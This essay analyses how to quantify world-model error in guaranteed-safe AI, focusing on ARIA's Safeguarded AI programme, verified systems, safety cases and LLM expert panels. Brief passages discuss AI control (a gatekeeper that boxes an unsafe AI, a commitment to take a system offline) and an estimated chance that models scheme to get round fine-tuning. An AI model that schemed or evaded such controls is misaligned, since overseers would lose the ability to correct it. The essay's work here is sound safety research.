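All this evidence concerns probabilities between 5% and 95%. Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance to each of 40 independent events. If 10% is right, the chance that nine or more happen is about 1.5%. If the true rate is 30%, that chance is 89%. A few dozen forecasts are therefore enough to detect a large error in probabilities near 10%, but detecting smaller errors takes many more. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements.

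Now suppose the engineer says that a world model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being inadequate. To confirm with 95% confidence that such estimates are not too optimistic, the regulator would need about 3 million comparable world models, all of them adequate. Even if the true chance were 100 times higher than the engineer says, the regulator would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. No industry has certified that many world models, let alone found out afterwards which were adequate.

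An expert can reach a small probability by multiplying larger ones. A doubt of 1 in 100 about each of three safeguards gives 1 in a million if the safeguards fail independently. Regulators could in principle check each 1 in 100 estimate against a few hundred cases, but the 1 in a million figure would still depend mostly on the assumption of independence.

### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is justified. They again started from the Sizewell B reactor, where a complex software system and a much simpler hardwired one could each shut the reactor down. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both may fail together more often than once in a million, because some demands are difficult for both. Experiments have confirmed that separately written programs do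 not fail independently.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask a different question about the simple system, which is whether it is perfect. By this they mean that it would never have a critical failure, however long it ran. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple one is imperfect. They assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Then

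$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the simple system as a whole, not of any particular demand. Once both probabilities are known, learning that the simple system is imperfect does not make the complex one more likely to fail on the next demand.

They think engineers can judge the probability of perfection more easily than a tiny failure rate. Realistic testing can support a failure rate down to about 1 in 10,000 per demand, but demonstrating a lower rate takes too long. A moderate probability of perfection is enough, and it can rest on a machine-checked proof or a complete analysis of a very simple design, either of which covers every demand at once. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* adds that a claim of perfection helps in estimating the chance that a system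 never fails in its lifetime, and bases the claim on the operating record of earlier, similar systems.

In Littlewood and Rushby's worked example, the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. They did not measure the added figure; they used the lowest that British nuclear assessors accept for common causes.

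They admit that nobody has experience in judging probabilities of perfection and that they have little idea what values assessors would give. The probability is also hard to interpret as a frequency. They suggest imagining all the programs the same development process might have produced, but nobody can sample from that collection.

A further objection is that the assessor's estimates for the two systems may not be independent. An engineer who sees the complex system fail in testing may start to doubt that the designers understood the requirements for either system. In a later paper on two-channel systems with a "quasi-perfect" channel, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe this problem as only partly solved. One partial solution is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that $p_B$ is too, can be 85% sure that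 the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. But if the remaining 15% has to count as possible failure, as in the total-risk inequality, the bound on total risk is about 15%, and the 1 in 100 million makes almost no difference to it.

A world model either supports the certified bound or does not, just as a program is either perfect or not. But Littlewood and Rushby's argument relies on a design simple enough to analyse completely, and an island's power grid is too complex for that. If the AI controller and the backup both rely on the 30% limit for inverters, doubt about that limit belongs in the common-cause term, which adding a second safeguard does not reduce.

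Littlewood and Rushby give an example of such a shared fault. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two of its four engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were in charge of moving fuel. The aircraft used the one it rated healthier, but that one could not transmit its commands. An independent device detected the low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. The fault was in the requirements, which poorly defined a healthy computer.

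### Where verified systems fail

Formally verified software has a short track record. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, although each system came with a machine-checked proof.

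| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not ensure that each request took effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

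Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study. They looked specifically for errors in the protocols, a common source of bugs in unverified systems, and found none. The bugs they did find came from false assumptions about things the proofs didn't cover. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its messages travelled by a method that can lose or duplicate them, and a duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. The code connecting the verified parts to their surroundings was usually only a few hundred lines long, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

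All three systems contained at least one such bug. The systems were research prototypes, not a random sample of verified systems. If they had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 37% of verified systems have such a bug. Fonseca and colleagues urge care in generalising from three systems and 16 bugs. A bug also need not make a particular safety bound false, so the 37% figure is not an estimate of model doubt.

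For a grid, the study is good evidence about where to look for errors, but it doesn't provide a usable error rate. The network's behaviour was well documented, and the researchers could duplicate a message at any time to see what happened. They built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Grid engineers can lower the voltage in one street, but they can't rehearse a storm that cuts power to half the island. An economy is even harder to test, because firms and households change their behaviour in response to whatever system is managing it. Assumptions about a grid or an economy are probably no more reliable than assumptions about a network connection, so the record is evidence against a very small model doubt, though it isn't enough to choose between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

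### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, this argument should be as close as possible to strict deduction, so that most of the doubt is about the evidence it rests on. Assessors weigh that evidence by how much it raises the probability of a claim, so a test that raises it from 98% to 99% has little weight, even though the final probability is high. The method sets no threshold for how much weight is enough, but when the evidence is weighty enough, assessors treat the claim as true in the argument and handle the remaining doubts separately.

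Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to a template argument that an AI system cannot help much with cyberattacks. They took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole would require 99.3% confidence in each component. They got the same figure whether they added the seven doubts or multiplied the seven confidences. By the same arithmetic, keeping total doubt to 1 in 10,000 would require keeping doubt about each component to about 1 in 70,000.

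They suspect that even 99.3% would be very hard to reach. One component was the claim that a company would take its AI system offline within a day if the safety claim became false, which is a prediction about executives who would lose money by doing so. They suggest that diverse arguments for the same claim might help. They conclude that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case, even though the numbers are hard to justify.

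Barrett and colleagues put figures on individual doubts using a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although its probabilities were less extreme. The panel then gave a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get round fine-tuning.

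Over ten repetitions, the panel's estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as a benefit, and it does make the procedure reproducible. But the variation would be just as small if all 50 copies shared the same mistaken idea, so it doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate.

### AI systems as judges

AI panels are attractive because human ones are slow and expensive. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), rates human specialists as the most valid source of estimates but notes that they are scarce, and lists AI-simulated experts as a possible replacement or supplement. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested how accurate such experts are. Lorenz and Fritz took published success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one rate at a time, and asked a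 panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others.

With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. By comparison, guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When a panel predicted a given success rate, the actual rates averaged within 1.6 to 4.1 points of it. The experts' stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases.

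An error of 2 percentage points is 200 times the islanders' limit of 1 in 10,000. Newer models may well be more accurate, but showing that one is accurate at such small probabilities would still take tens of thousands of cases with known answers. Ordinary probabilities require far fewer cases. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) recommends always recalibrating a model's answers, using at least 15 such cases for each model and subject. It also found that larger models help, but extra reasoning does not always help.

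### AI systems as authors of world models

An AI system can also write the world model, usually as a program that people can read. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 models write programs encoding the rules of games, which a planner used to choose its moves. The usual check compares the program with the real game over a sample of random play. In one game, the instructions left out a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. The resulting program could pass the check with 100% accuracy, and it was over 98% accurate on the positions the planner visited. Yet a planner without the rule won 40.4% of its games against one with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both had them.

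Random play can miss a rare rule just as the grid's records can miss a rare event. A check of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of missing a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games. Larger samples make the check more likely to reject the program, but they did not help the AI repair it. The models correctly encoded the rules they were given but never inferred the missing one from examples, even when Aguilar Martín chose examples that showed it. An AI author with this weakness would write the textbook equations for the island correctly but leave out the inverters that disconnect, unless somebody mentioned them.

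Aguilar Martín also built a small hidden-information game with a deliberately faulty world model. A check of 2,000 random games found no errors, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. The equivalent for a grid is to test the model in the states the new controller will steer it into, which is possible only where engineers can observe the real grid in those states.

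Other measurements also show that accurate predictions are not enough. In *Agent2World* (2025), world models written by two methods predicted the next state almost equally well in discrete settings (91.7% and 91.4% accuracy) but differed markedly in how useful they were for planning. All the methods did worse when quantities varied continuously, as they do on a grid. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) reports that a program written and repaired by an AI often predicts single steps correctly but contains the wrong physical law. In the paper's method, the AI proposes a family of programs, and the method then fits the constants to data and keeps the program that best predicts longer sequences. It averaged 91.8% on four control tasks, against a ceiling of 96.2% with the true simulator. Adding a verified physics solver helped only when the data included the events that the solver modelled.

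### When fifty copies agree

A regulator might ask fifty copies of an AI system whether a world model is adequate and be reassured if they agree. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how informative such agreement is by having 15 small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. The copies' answers varied independently around their model's average, but that average was often wrong, so the errors of two copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.9. For two different models, the correlation was about 0.6.

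If $n$ estimates have equally large errors and each pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. For fifty copies with a correlation of 0.9, this is about 1.1. For fifty different models with a correlation of 0.6, it is about 1.6. More copies reduce the scatter, which makes the panel look surer, but they leave the shared error in place.

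Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Cooke's weights can help when some panel members are unreliable, as *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found for panels of AI models, but they can't correct an error that every member makes.

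Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each have a failure rate of $1/n$ and fail independently, their joint failure rate is $1/n^2$. They mention an ensemble of different AI models as a possible use. Suppose two AI reviewers each overlook a fatal omission in 1 world model out of 10. Both would overlook it in 1 out of 100 if their mistakes were independent, but in about 6 out of 100 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Choosing the two best reviewers may therefore mean choosing two that overlook the same things. If one of them also wrote the world model, its review is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

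## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has dealt with model error

When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, it planned for AI systems to help write world models and for people to check them. In the programme's original thesis, its first director, Dalrymple, called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. Frontier AI (the most capable models available) would help experts in a field such as power engineering write the world model and the safety specification. It would also search for a proof that bounds the probability of harm relative to that world model, and a small, formally verified program would check the proof. Finally, developers would retrain the frontier AI into a network that a verifier could analyse, and this network would serve as the controller.

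Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof. ARIA described that AI in an April 2025 call for proposals as too unsafe to deploy directly but usable inside a secure box. People would have to place more trust in the world model, because no program can check it against the world. Dalrymple wanted human teams to audit the model so that it could serve as a "root of trust", the part of the system that everyone accepts without further proof. Both people and proof checkers therefore had to be able to read the modelling language.

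The programme could have avoided most of this work by proving only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but Dalrymple rejected that option because such a proof can't establish any kind of physical safety.

Dalrymple also wanted rival countries and companies to agree to follow the gatekeeper route. They might find this rational if the route took less than 15 years and kept more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. ARIA hoped that demonstrating a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain would lead to a scientific consensus that this was feasible.

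### Where the error figure was to come from

ARIA planned to gather several kinds of evidence about world models, but its plans did not set out how to turn that evidence into a measure of how much to doubt a model.

| Source of evidence | What ARIA planned in 2024 and 2025 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Teams of people audit the world model | How likely an audit is to miss a fatal error |
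| Bayesian inference | AI systems update models on measurements | Whether any candidate model is adequate |
| Knightian uncertainty | The modelling language can express sets of possibilities | How wide the sets have to be |
| Data from operations | Application teams design tests of predictive models | How accurate a model has to be |
| Run-time monitoring | Software compares incoming data with the model | How much harm can happen before an alarm |

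The 2025 call came closest to putting a figure on model error. ARIA wrote that, because the world model is uncertain, a system might estimate a bound on the probability of violating the specification and reject any plan whose bound is above a threshold. This works for uncertainty that the engineers have written into the model, such as the range of inverter settings on the island. But the call did not require anyone to include in the estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong.

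ARIA wanted the world model to be open to human audit, to agree with current science and to predict the effects of any relevant intervention. It asked applicants to propose their own metrics for the world-modelling work, with off-the-shelf tools as a baseline. A team could have measured accuracy against the real world, or instead how quickly experts produced a model.

One item in Dalrymple's plan might have concealed model error. AI systems were to clean data by proposing "patches which make the data consistent and plausible". This is useful when a sensor has recorded a voltage in the wrong unit. But in August 1996, the western North American grid had growing oscillations that were implausible according to its standard model. A program that used that model to judge plausibility might have changed the recording to fit the model.

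The programme protected against model error mainly by choosing problems where that error should be small. Dalrymple wanted applications that were "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus about how they work and no great difficulty in measuring them. They also had to be predictable, meaning that small differences in starting conditions would not make the forecast useless. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts", which more computing power and better proof search can overcome.

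That filter is sensible, but some of the suggested applications would have trouble passing it. One is weather prediction, the textbook example of sensitivity to starting conditions. Grids were at the top of the list, and their physics is known, but one of the suggested grid projects was to keep network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. That project would hardly be needed if measurement were easy. It would also reduce uncertainty about the island's model more than any other project on the list.

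### Theories of combined uncertainty

ARIA funded 22 theory projects. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the teams were to find new ways of "representing different sources of uncertainty" and jointly write one dissertation-length definition of the languages used for models, specifications and certificates.

Combining probability with Knightian uncertainty is difficult because the order in which a model resolves them can change the worst-case risk. Suppose a storm hits either the north or the south of an island, with equal probability. All the old inverters are in one half, but nobody knows which, and there will be a blackout if the storm hits that half. If the model fixes the inverters' location before drawing the storm at random, the worst-case risk of a blackout is 50%. If it draws the storm first, the verifier can then place the inverters in whichever half was hit, and the worst-case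 risk is 100%.

The location of the inverters and the path of the storm are independent, so the order in which an engineer writes them down should not matter. Mathematicians call a way of combining steps commutative if swapping independent steps never changes the result. According to Dalrymple's thesis, the known ways of combining probability, Knightian uncertainty and steps that may never finish lack this property. Participants in a December 2023 workshop suggested naming the uncertain quantities, which would presumably let a model refer back to one fixed location for the inverters.

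This kind of mistake makes a bound too pessimistic if the location is in fact fixed, and too optimistic if an engineer treats something as fixed when it can respond to events, such as the behaviour of an attacker who waits for a storm. Good theory would help engineers state which case they mean, but they would still have to find out which is true.

Several projects study how to compare or simplify models. Filippo Bonchi leads one on metrics, which in this field measure how differently two systems behave, as Bian and Abate's distance does. Fernando Rosas leads another on describing a world model at several scales. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory, now closed, belongs to the same line of research as the infra-Bayesian bounds that ARIA helped to fund. All of this mathematics can bound the gap between formal models, but observation is needed to estimate how far a model is from a real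 system such as an island.

The software teams have begun to choose a modelling language. Ink & Switch, a research lab working on the programme's tools, is investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. A Petri net represents a system as tokens that move between places. "Coloured" means that each token carries data, and "dynamic" means that the data can change continuously between moves. On the island, each inverter could be a token that carries its own voltage setting and moves from "connected" to "disconnected" when the voltage falls below that setting. This would represent 1,000 different settings clearly, but somebody would have to record them first.

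### Grids, clinical trials and medicines

In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to prepare applications, with more than £8 million to follow for the best of them. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams as nine. In its call, ARIA asked the teams to draft models by hand, gain access to data and design tests "to validate & improve the performance of predictive models".

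SAGEflex, a grid project led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford, is about coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Its main published result so far is a training method that Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) describe in *GradMAP*. They trained 1,000 separate neural networks, each controlling one household's battery, heat pump or generator using only local information. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. In tests on data not used for training, the method had among the lowest operating costs and violations of the grid's limits.

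The networks learn from a mathematical model of the wires. Let $s$ be the power that each home feeds in or takes out, and $v$ the voltages around the network. The laws of electricity give a set of equations $F(v, s) = 0$, which a program solves for $v$. The same equations then show how the voltages would respond to a small change in power:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial s} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}.$$

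Each neural network uses this to adjust its behaviour so that the voltages stay within limits. Zhou and colleagues call the calculation exact, which is true for the grid described by $F$. But if the utility's records put a street on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the 1,000 neural networks would learn to relieve the wrong phase, and the calculated voltages would still appear to be within limits.

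Zhou and colleagues assume that the user has the network model, and they tested the method on a standard benchmark network. They reduced one source of model error by using battery efficiency curves fitted to measurements. Researchers often assume instead that a battery loses the same fraction of energy at any power level, which can make simulations differ significantly from reality. Zhou and colleagues also simplified battery wear and assumed that a thermostat keeps every home within its comfort range.

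Training a controller to avoid violations does not prove a bound on them. The project's own page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, reports no comparison between a world model and a working grid. The project's stated aims were to develop test problems and a software platform that could run the gatekeeper workflow, so it may not have needed such a comparison yet.

The pharmaceutical project, SAILS, spent more time with the people who would use its models. According to ARIA's programme page, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and "validated" the most promising applications. "Validated" here refers to whether an application is worth pursuing, not whether a model predicts what happens to a shipment. Ink & Switch cites figures from HASH's report: €4 billion worth of vaccines is wasted each year in Europe's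 cold chain, and medicines that get too warm or too cold cause losses of more than $35 billion a year worldwide.

HASH also created representative synthetic data for modelling and experiments. This data can show whether the software works and let developers compare two planning methods without using commercial records. But it is poor evidence about model error, because its creators decide how the shipments behave. If they leave out pallets that stand on hot tarmac during a customs strike, the data will contain no vaccines spoiled that way, and a model that also omits this cause can still fit the data perfectly.

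Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project on trial design with Nobuko Yoshida's research group at Oxford. Yoshida also leads an Oxford project with Dave Parker that uses probabilistic models to verify AI for business processes. Neither project appears to have published a test of a world model against real outcomes. A clinical-trial model would be one of the easier ones to test, since researchers could check its predictions of recruitment and dropout against trials that have already finished.

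### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning phase, which would have funded a single non-profit organisation to develop AI for writing world models, reasoning about them, verifying plans and training controllers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without its help, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple therefore thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team, and the agency ended the selection early.

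ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. It later cancelled the second phase of applications to grids, supply chains and other physical systems, although existing projects could finish and a few might get extensions. It again cited the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. The applications were meant to show a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. A safer way of deploying it would do less to reduce the overall risk if anyone could obtain a powerful model and run it without a gatekeeper.

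Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, gave another reason in the May 2026 thesis: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first focus is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proving that software and hardware are secure. ARIA did not give model error as a reason for any of these changes.

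The programme is likely to learn less about model error after these changes. The cancelled phase would have developed two to four applications into deployable products, and daily use of those products would have produced the records engineers need to check a world model against reality. ARIA now also relies on general-purpose AI to help write the models. These systems have become much better at mathematics and programming, but skill at proving theorems from stated assumptions is weak evidence that they will notice when an assumption is missing.

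As the tools mature, Ammann still wants to reach physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices. Some of these would use a version of the Simplex architecture, with one certificate for the whole arrangement. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

The new thesis puts more emphasis on helping people find errors. It proposes software that shows auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that helps experts state what they know but have never written down. It also raises the question of why a regulator should believe that a vendor's proof "actually pertains to the system in question, and not some other system". Cryptography may help to show that the vendor installed the controller it verified, but it can't show that the vendor modelled the right island.

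### From correctness to consistency

Ammann also hopes to apply the tools to scientific models of climate, epidemics, ecosystems and economies. Evidence in these fields comes from many kinds of sources, and scientists often disagree about what causes what. She suggests this may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

The thesis does not define consistency, but presumably a program would check whether the parts of a model contradict each other or the evidence. Suppose one team models an epidemic in which each patient infects 0.4 people a day for five days, or two people in total. Another team, planning hospital beds for the same epidemic, assumes each patient infects 1.3 people. A program can find this contradiction because both assumptions are formal statements. If the second team had also assumed two people, the models would pass the check even if the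 true number were three.

This is a more realistic aim for such fields than a safety certificate. Scientists would find some errors sooner and could trace a policy recommendation back to its assumptions. But consistency puts no upper limit on model doubt, so a government could not use it to certify that a plan for lifting a lockdown has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of overwhelming hospitals.

### Why software is easier to model than a grid

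ARIA's August 2024 call excluded verified software. The agency considered it highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because the world model is "implicit in the specification logic", but thought AI researchers already accepted it as possible and valuable. Two years later, verified software is the programme's main focus.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. They assumed that the compiler, a small amount of low-level code and the hardware were correct. The world model behind the proof is therefore mostly a description of a programming language and a processor.

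That description can be wrong too. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change bits in a neighbouring row, which a model of ideal memory does not allow. An attacker who can do this may be able to bypass the protections of a correctly verified program.

The strongest evidence that such assumptions can hold in practice comes from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. These tests are more informative about model error than another proof would have been, because the testers attacked physical machines and could exploit any false assumption they found. They did not produce a probability, since other attackers might try something different. They also tested only the helicopter's computer security. A guarantee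 that an AI pilot would not crash it would also require a model of wind, rotors and engines.

Engineers have several advantages when they model a processor rather than the island's grid. The manufacturer built the processor to match a written description, whereas nobody built the grid from its world model. Processors also come in large numbers, so rare faults show up sooner. If 10 million copies of a chip are in use and each shows a certain fault once in 1,000 years, users will encounter it about 10,000 times a year. With only one grid, the islanders would wait 1,000 years on average to see a fault that rare.

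Attackers reduce this advantage. Suppose a program fails on exactly one of the $2^{64}$ possible values of an input. Running $2^{64}$ random tests at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but an attacker who can read the code might find that value in an afternoon. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of security, and a proof that covers every input is much stronger evidence. The assumptions about hardware also have to hold under attack.

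In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. On the island, it could guarantee that the diesel plant accepts only commands from the control room. That proof would depend on the firewall's hardware and the secrecy of its keys, but not on the weather, the football or the inverters. The islanders would have good reason to trust the proof, but it would not give them a bound on the risk of a blackout, because the firewall would also let through a disastrous command from the control room's own AI controller.

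## Whether a stated probability of model error means anything

Even with a verified firewall, the islanders' regulator has to decide about the AI controller. Suppose the engineers report that its model doubt is 1 in 10,000. The true risk under the controller is either within the certified bound or above it, and which one is not a matter of chance. The figure could describe how often comparable models turn out to be inadequate, how strongly the engineers believe this model is inadequate, or how strongly the evidence supports that belief.

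### Counting comparable models

If the figure is a frequency, the report is true when 1 in 10,000 comparable world models turn out to be inadequate. Bridge engineers have numbers of roughly this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a failure rate for modern bridges of less than 0.4% per decade, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. That rate counts bridges that failed for any reason, including wrong equations, so engineers don't have to add a separate term for model uncertainty.

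The island has no such record, and the regulator would first have to decide which models are comparable, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose auditors had followed up 200 certified grid models and found 4 of them inadequate, or 2%. Among the 20 that described grids with a lot of rooftop solar, 3 were inadequate, or 15%. The island's model belongs to both groups. The models in the smaller group are more like the island's, but they provide less data. If the regulator counts only models of islands with one diesel plant, one wind farm and an AI controller, the group has a single member, and its frequency of inadequate models is either 0 or 1.

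Even with an agreed group of models, the regulator would need to check about 30,000 of them, and find all of them adequate, to support a model-error probability of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A one-off model of a new situation can't meet that test, though a model of a mass-produced chip might.

### Betting on the model

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, treated probabilities as betting prices. An engineer assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the model being inadequate if £1 seems to them a fair price for a ticket that pays £10,000 if it is. On this view, the stated probability is a true or false claim about what the engineer considers a fair bet, so a colleague who puts the probability at 1 in 100 does not contradict it.

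The engineer's prices must be consistent to avoid a guaranteed loss. Suppose the engineer sells one ticket for £1 that pays £10,000 if the model is inadequate, and another for £9,998 that pays £10,000 if it is adequate. The engineer collects £9,999 but must pay out £10,000 either way. But an engineer who puts the chance that the model is inadequate at 1 in 10 can also set consistent prices, so the regulator can't use consistency to decide whom to believe.

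Outcomes can help to separate good forecasters of model error from bad ones, and even a forecast about a one-off model can be scored. But the usual outcome, that the model was adequate, is almost no evidence about the forecaster. Suppose a confident engineer puts the probability that a model is inadequate at 1 in 10,000 and a cautious one puts it at 1 in 100. If the model proves adequate, the evidence favours the confident engineer by only 1.01 to 1, whereas if it proves inadequate, the evidence favours the cautious one by 100 to 1. The two would have to forecast about 300 models, all adequate, before the evidence favoured the confident engineer by 20 to 1. Separating 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 in the same way would take about 3,300 models.

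Someone also has to settle the bet on whether the model is adequate, and waiting to see if a blackout happens is not enough. If the true risk of a blackout were 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the islanders' limit, they would still have a 74% chance of going thirty years without one. A single blackout would not settle the bet either, since an adequate model allows for occasional blackouts. Engineers can settle narrower bets, such as whether more than 30% of the inverters disconnect at a given voltage, by testing a sample of them. This makes it easier to hold engineers to account for their beliefs about listed assumptions than for a belief that the model is adequate, which also depends on whatever they left off the list.

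Engineers who give very small probabilities of model error are often unsure of the order of magnitude. Suppose an engineer says "1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten", and considers 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely. The average of those two probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, which is the probability the engineer should use when betting. Reporting 1 in 10,000 would understate it by a factor of five.

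### What the evidence supports

John Maynard Keynes and, later, Rudolf Carnap thought of probability as a relation between evidence and a hypothesis. In this sense, the engineers' report is true if their evidence supports "the model is inadequate" to a degree of exactly 1 in 10,000, whatever anybody believes. An overconfident engineer would be wrong even before anyone knew how the model performed. This sense of probability is probably the closest to what a regulator wants to know.

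The difficulty is finding a rule that turns evidence into a number. Carnap studied a family of rules for doing so. If $n$ comparable models have all been adequate, the probability that the next one is inadequate is

$$\frac{\lambda/2}{n+\lambda},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means learning more slowly from experience. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 gives Laplace's well-known rule of succession.

| Models so far, all adequate | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
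|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.98% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.50% |

Depending on the choice of $\lambda$, the same 100 models support a doubt of 0.5% or 25%, and they provide no reason to prefer one $\lambda$ to another. For a model with no predecessors, every $\lambda$ gives 50%, however carefully the engineers worked. Their care matters, but there is no accepted rule for converting an audit or a survey of inverters into a degree of support. People can still agree on whether evidence should raise or lower the doubt. If the engineers record every inverter's settings and find them all within the modelled range, the doubt should fall, even if nobody can state its value before or after.

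### The case against guarantees about the world

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have mostly attacked the guarantees themselves, but their arguments are also reasons to expect a high probability of model error. In the fullest critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove things about the world. Social systems are worse, because it is unclear what to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, and a true photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

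One of Dickson's main examples is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. Simulating a whole body would also require a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

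Dickson's other main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The verification did not cover parachutes, dust or defective transistors. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

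The Mars example is stronger because it concerns a real proof and a real record. The DNA example shows that one way of getting a guarantee is hopeless, but toxicologists judge chemicals without simulating the human body. Dickson would reply that toxicologists produce estimates, and that an estimated 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee of never making one.

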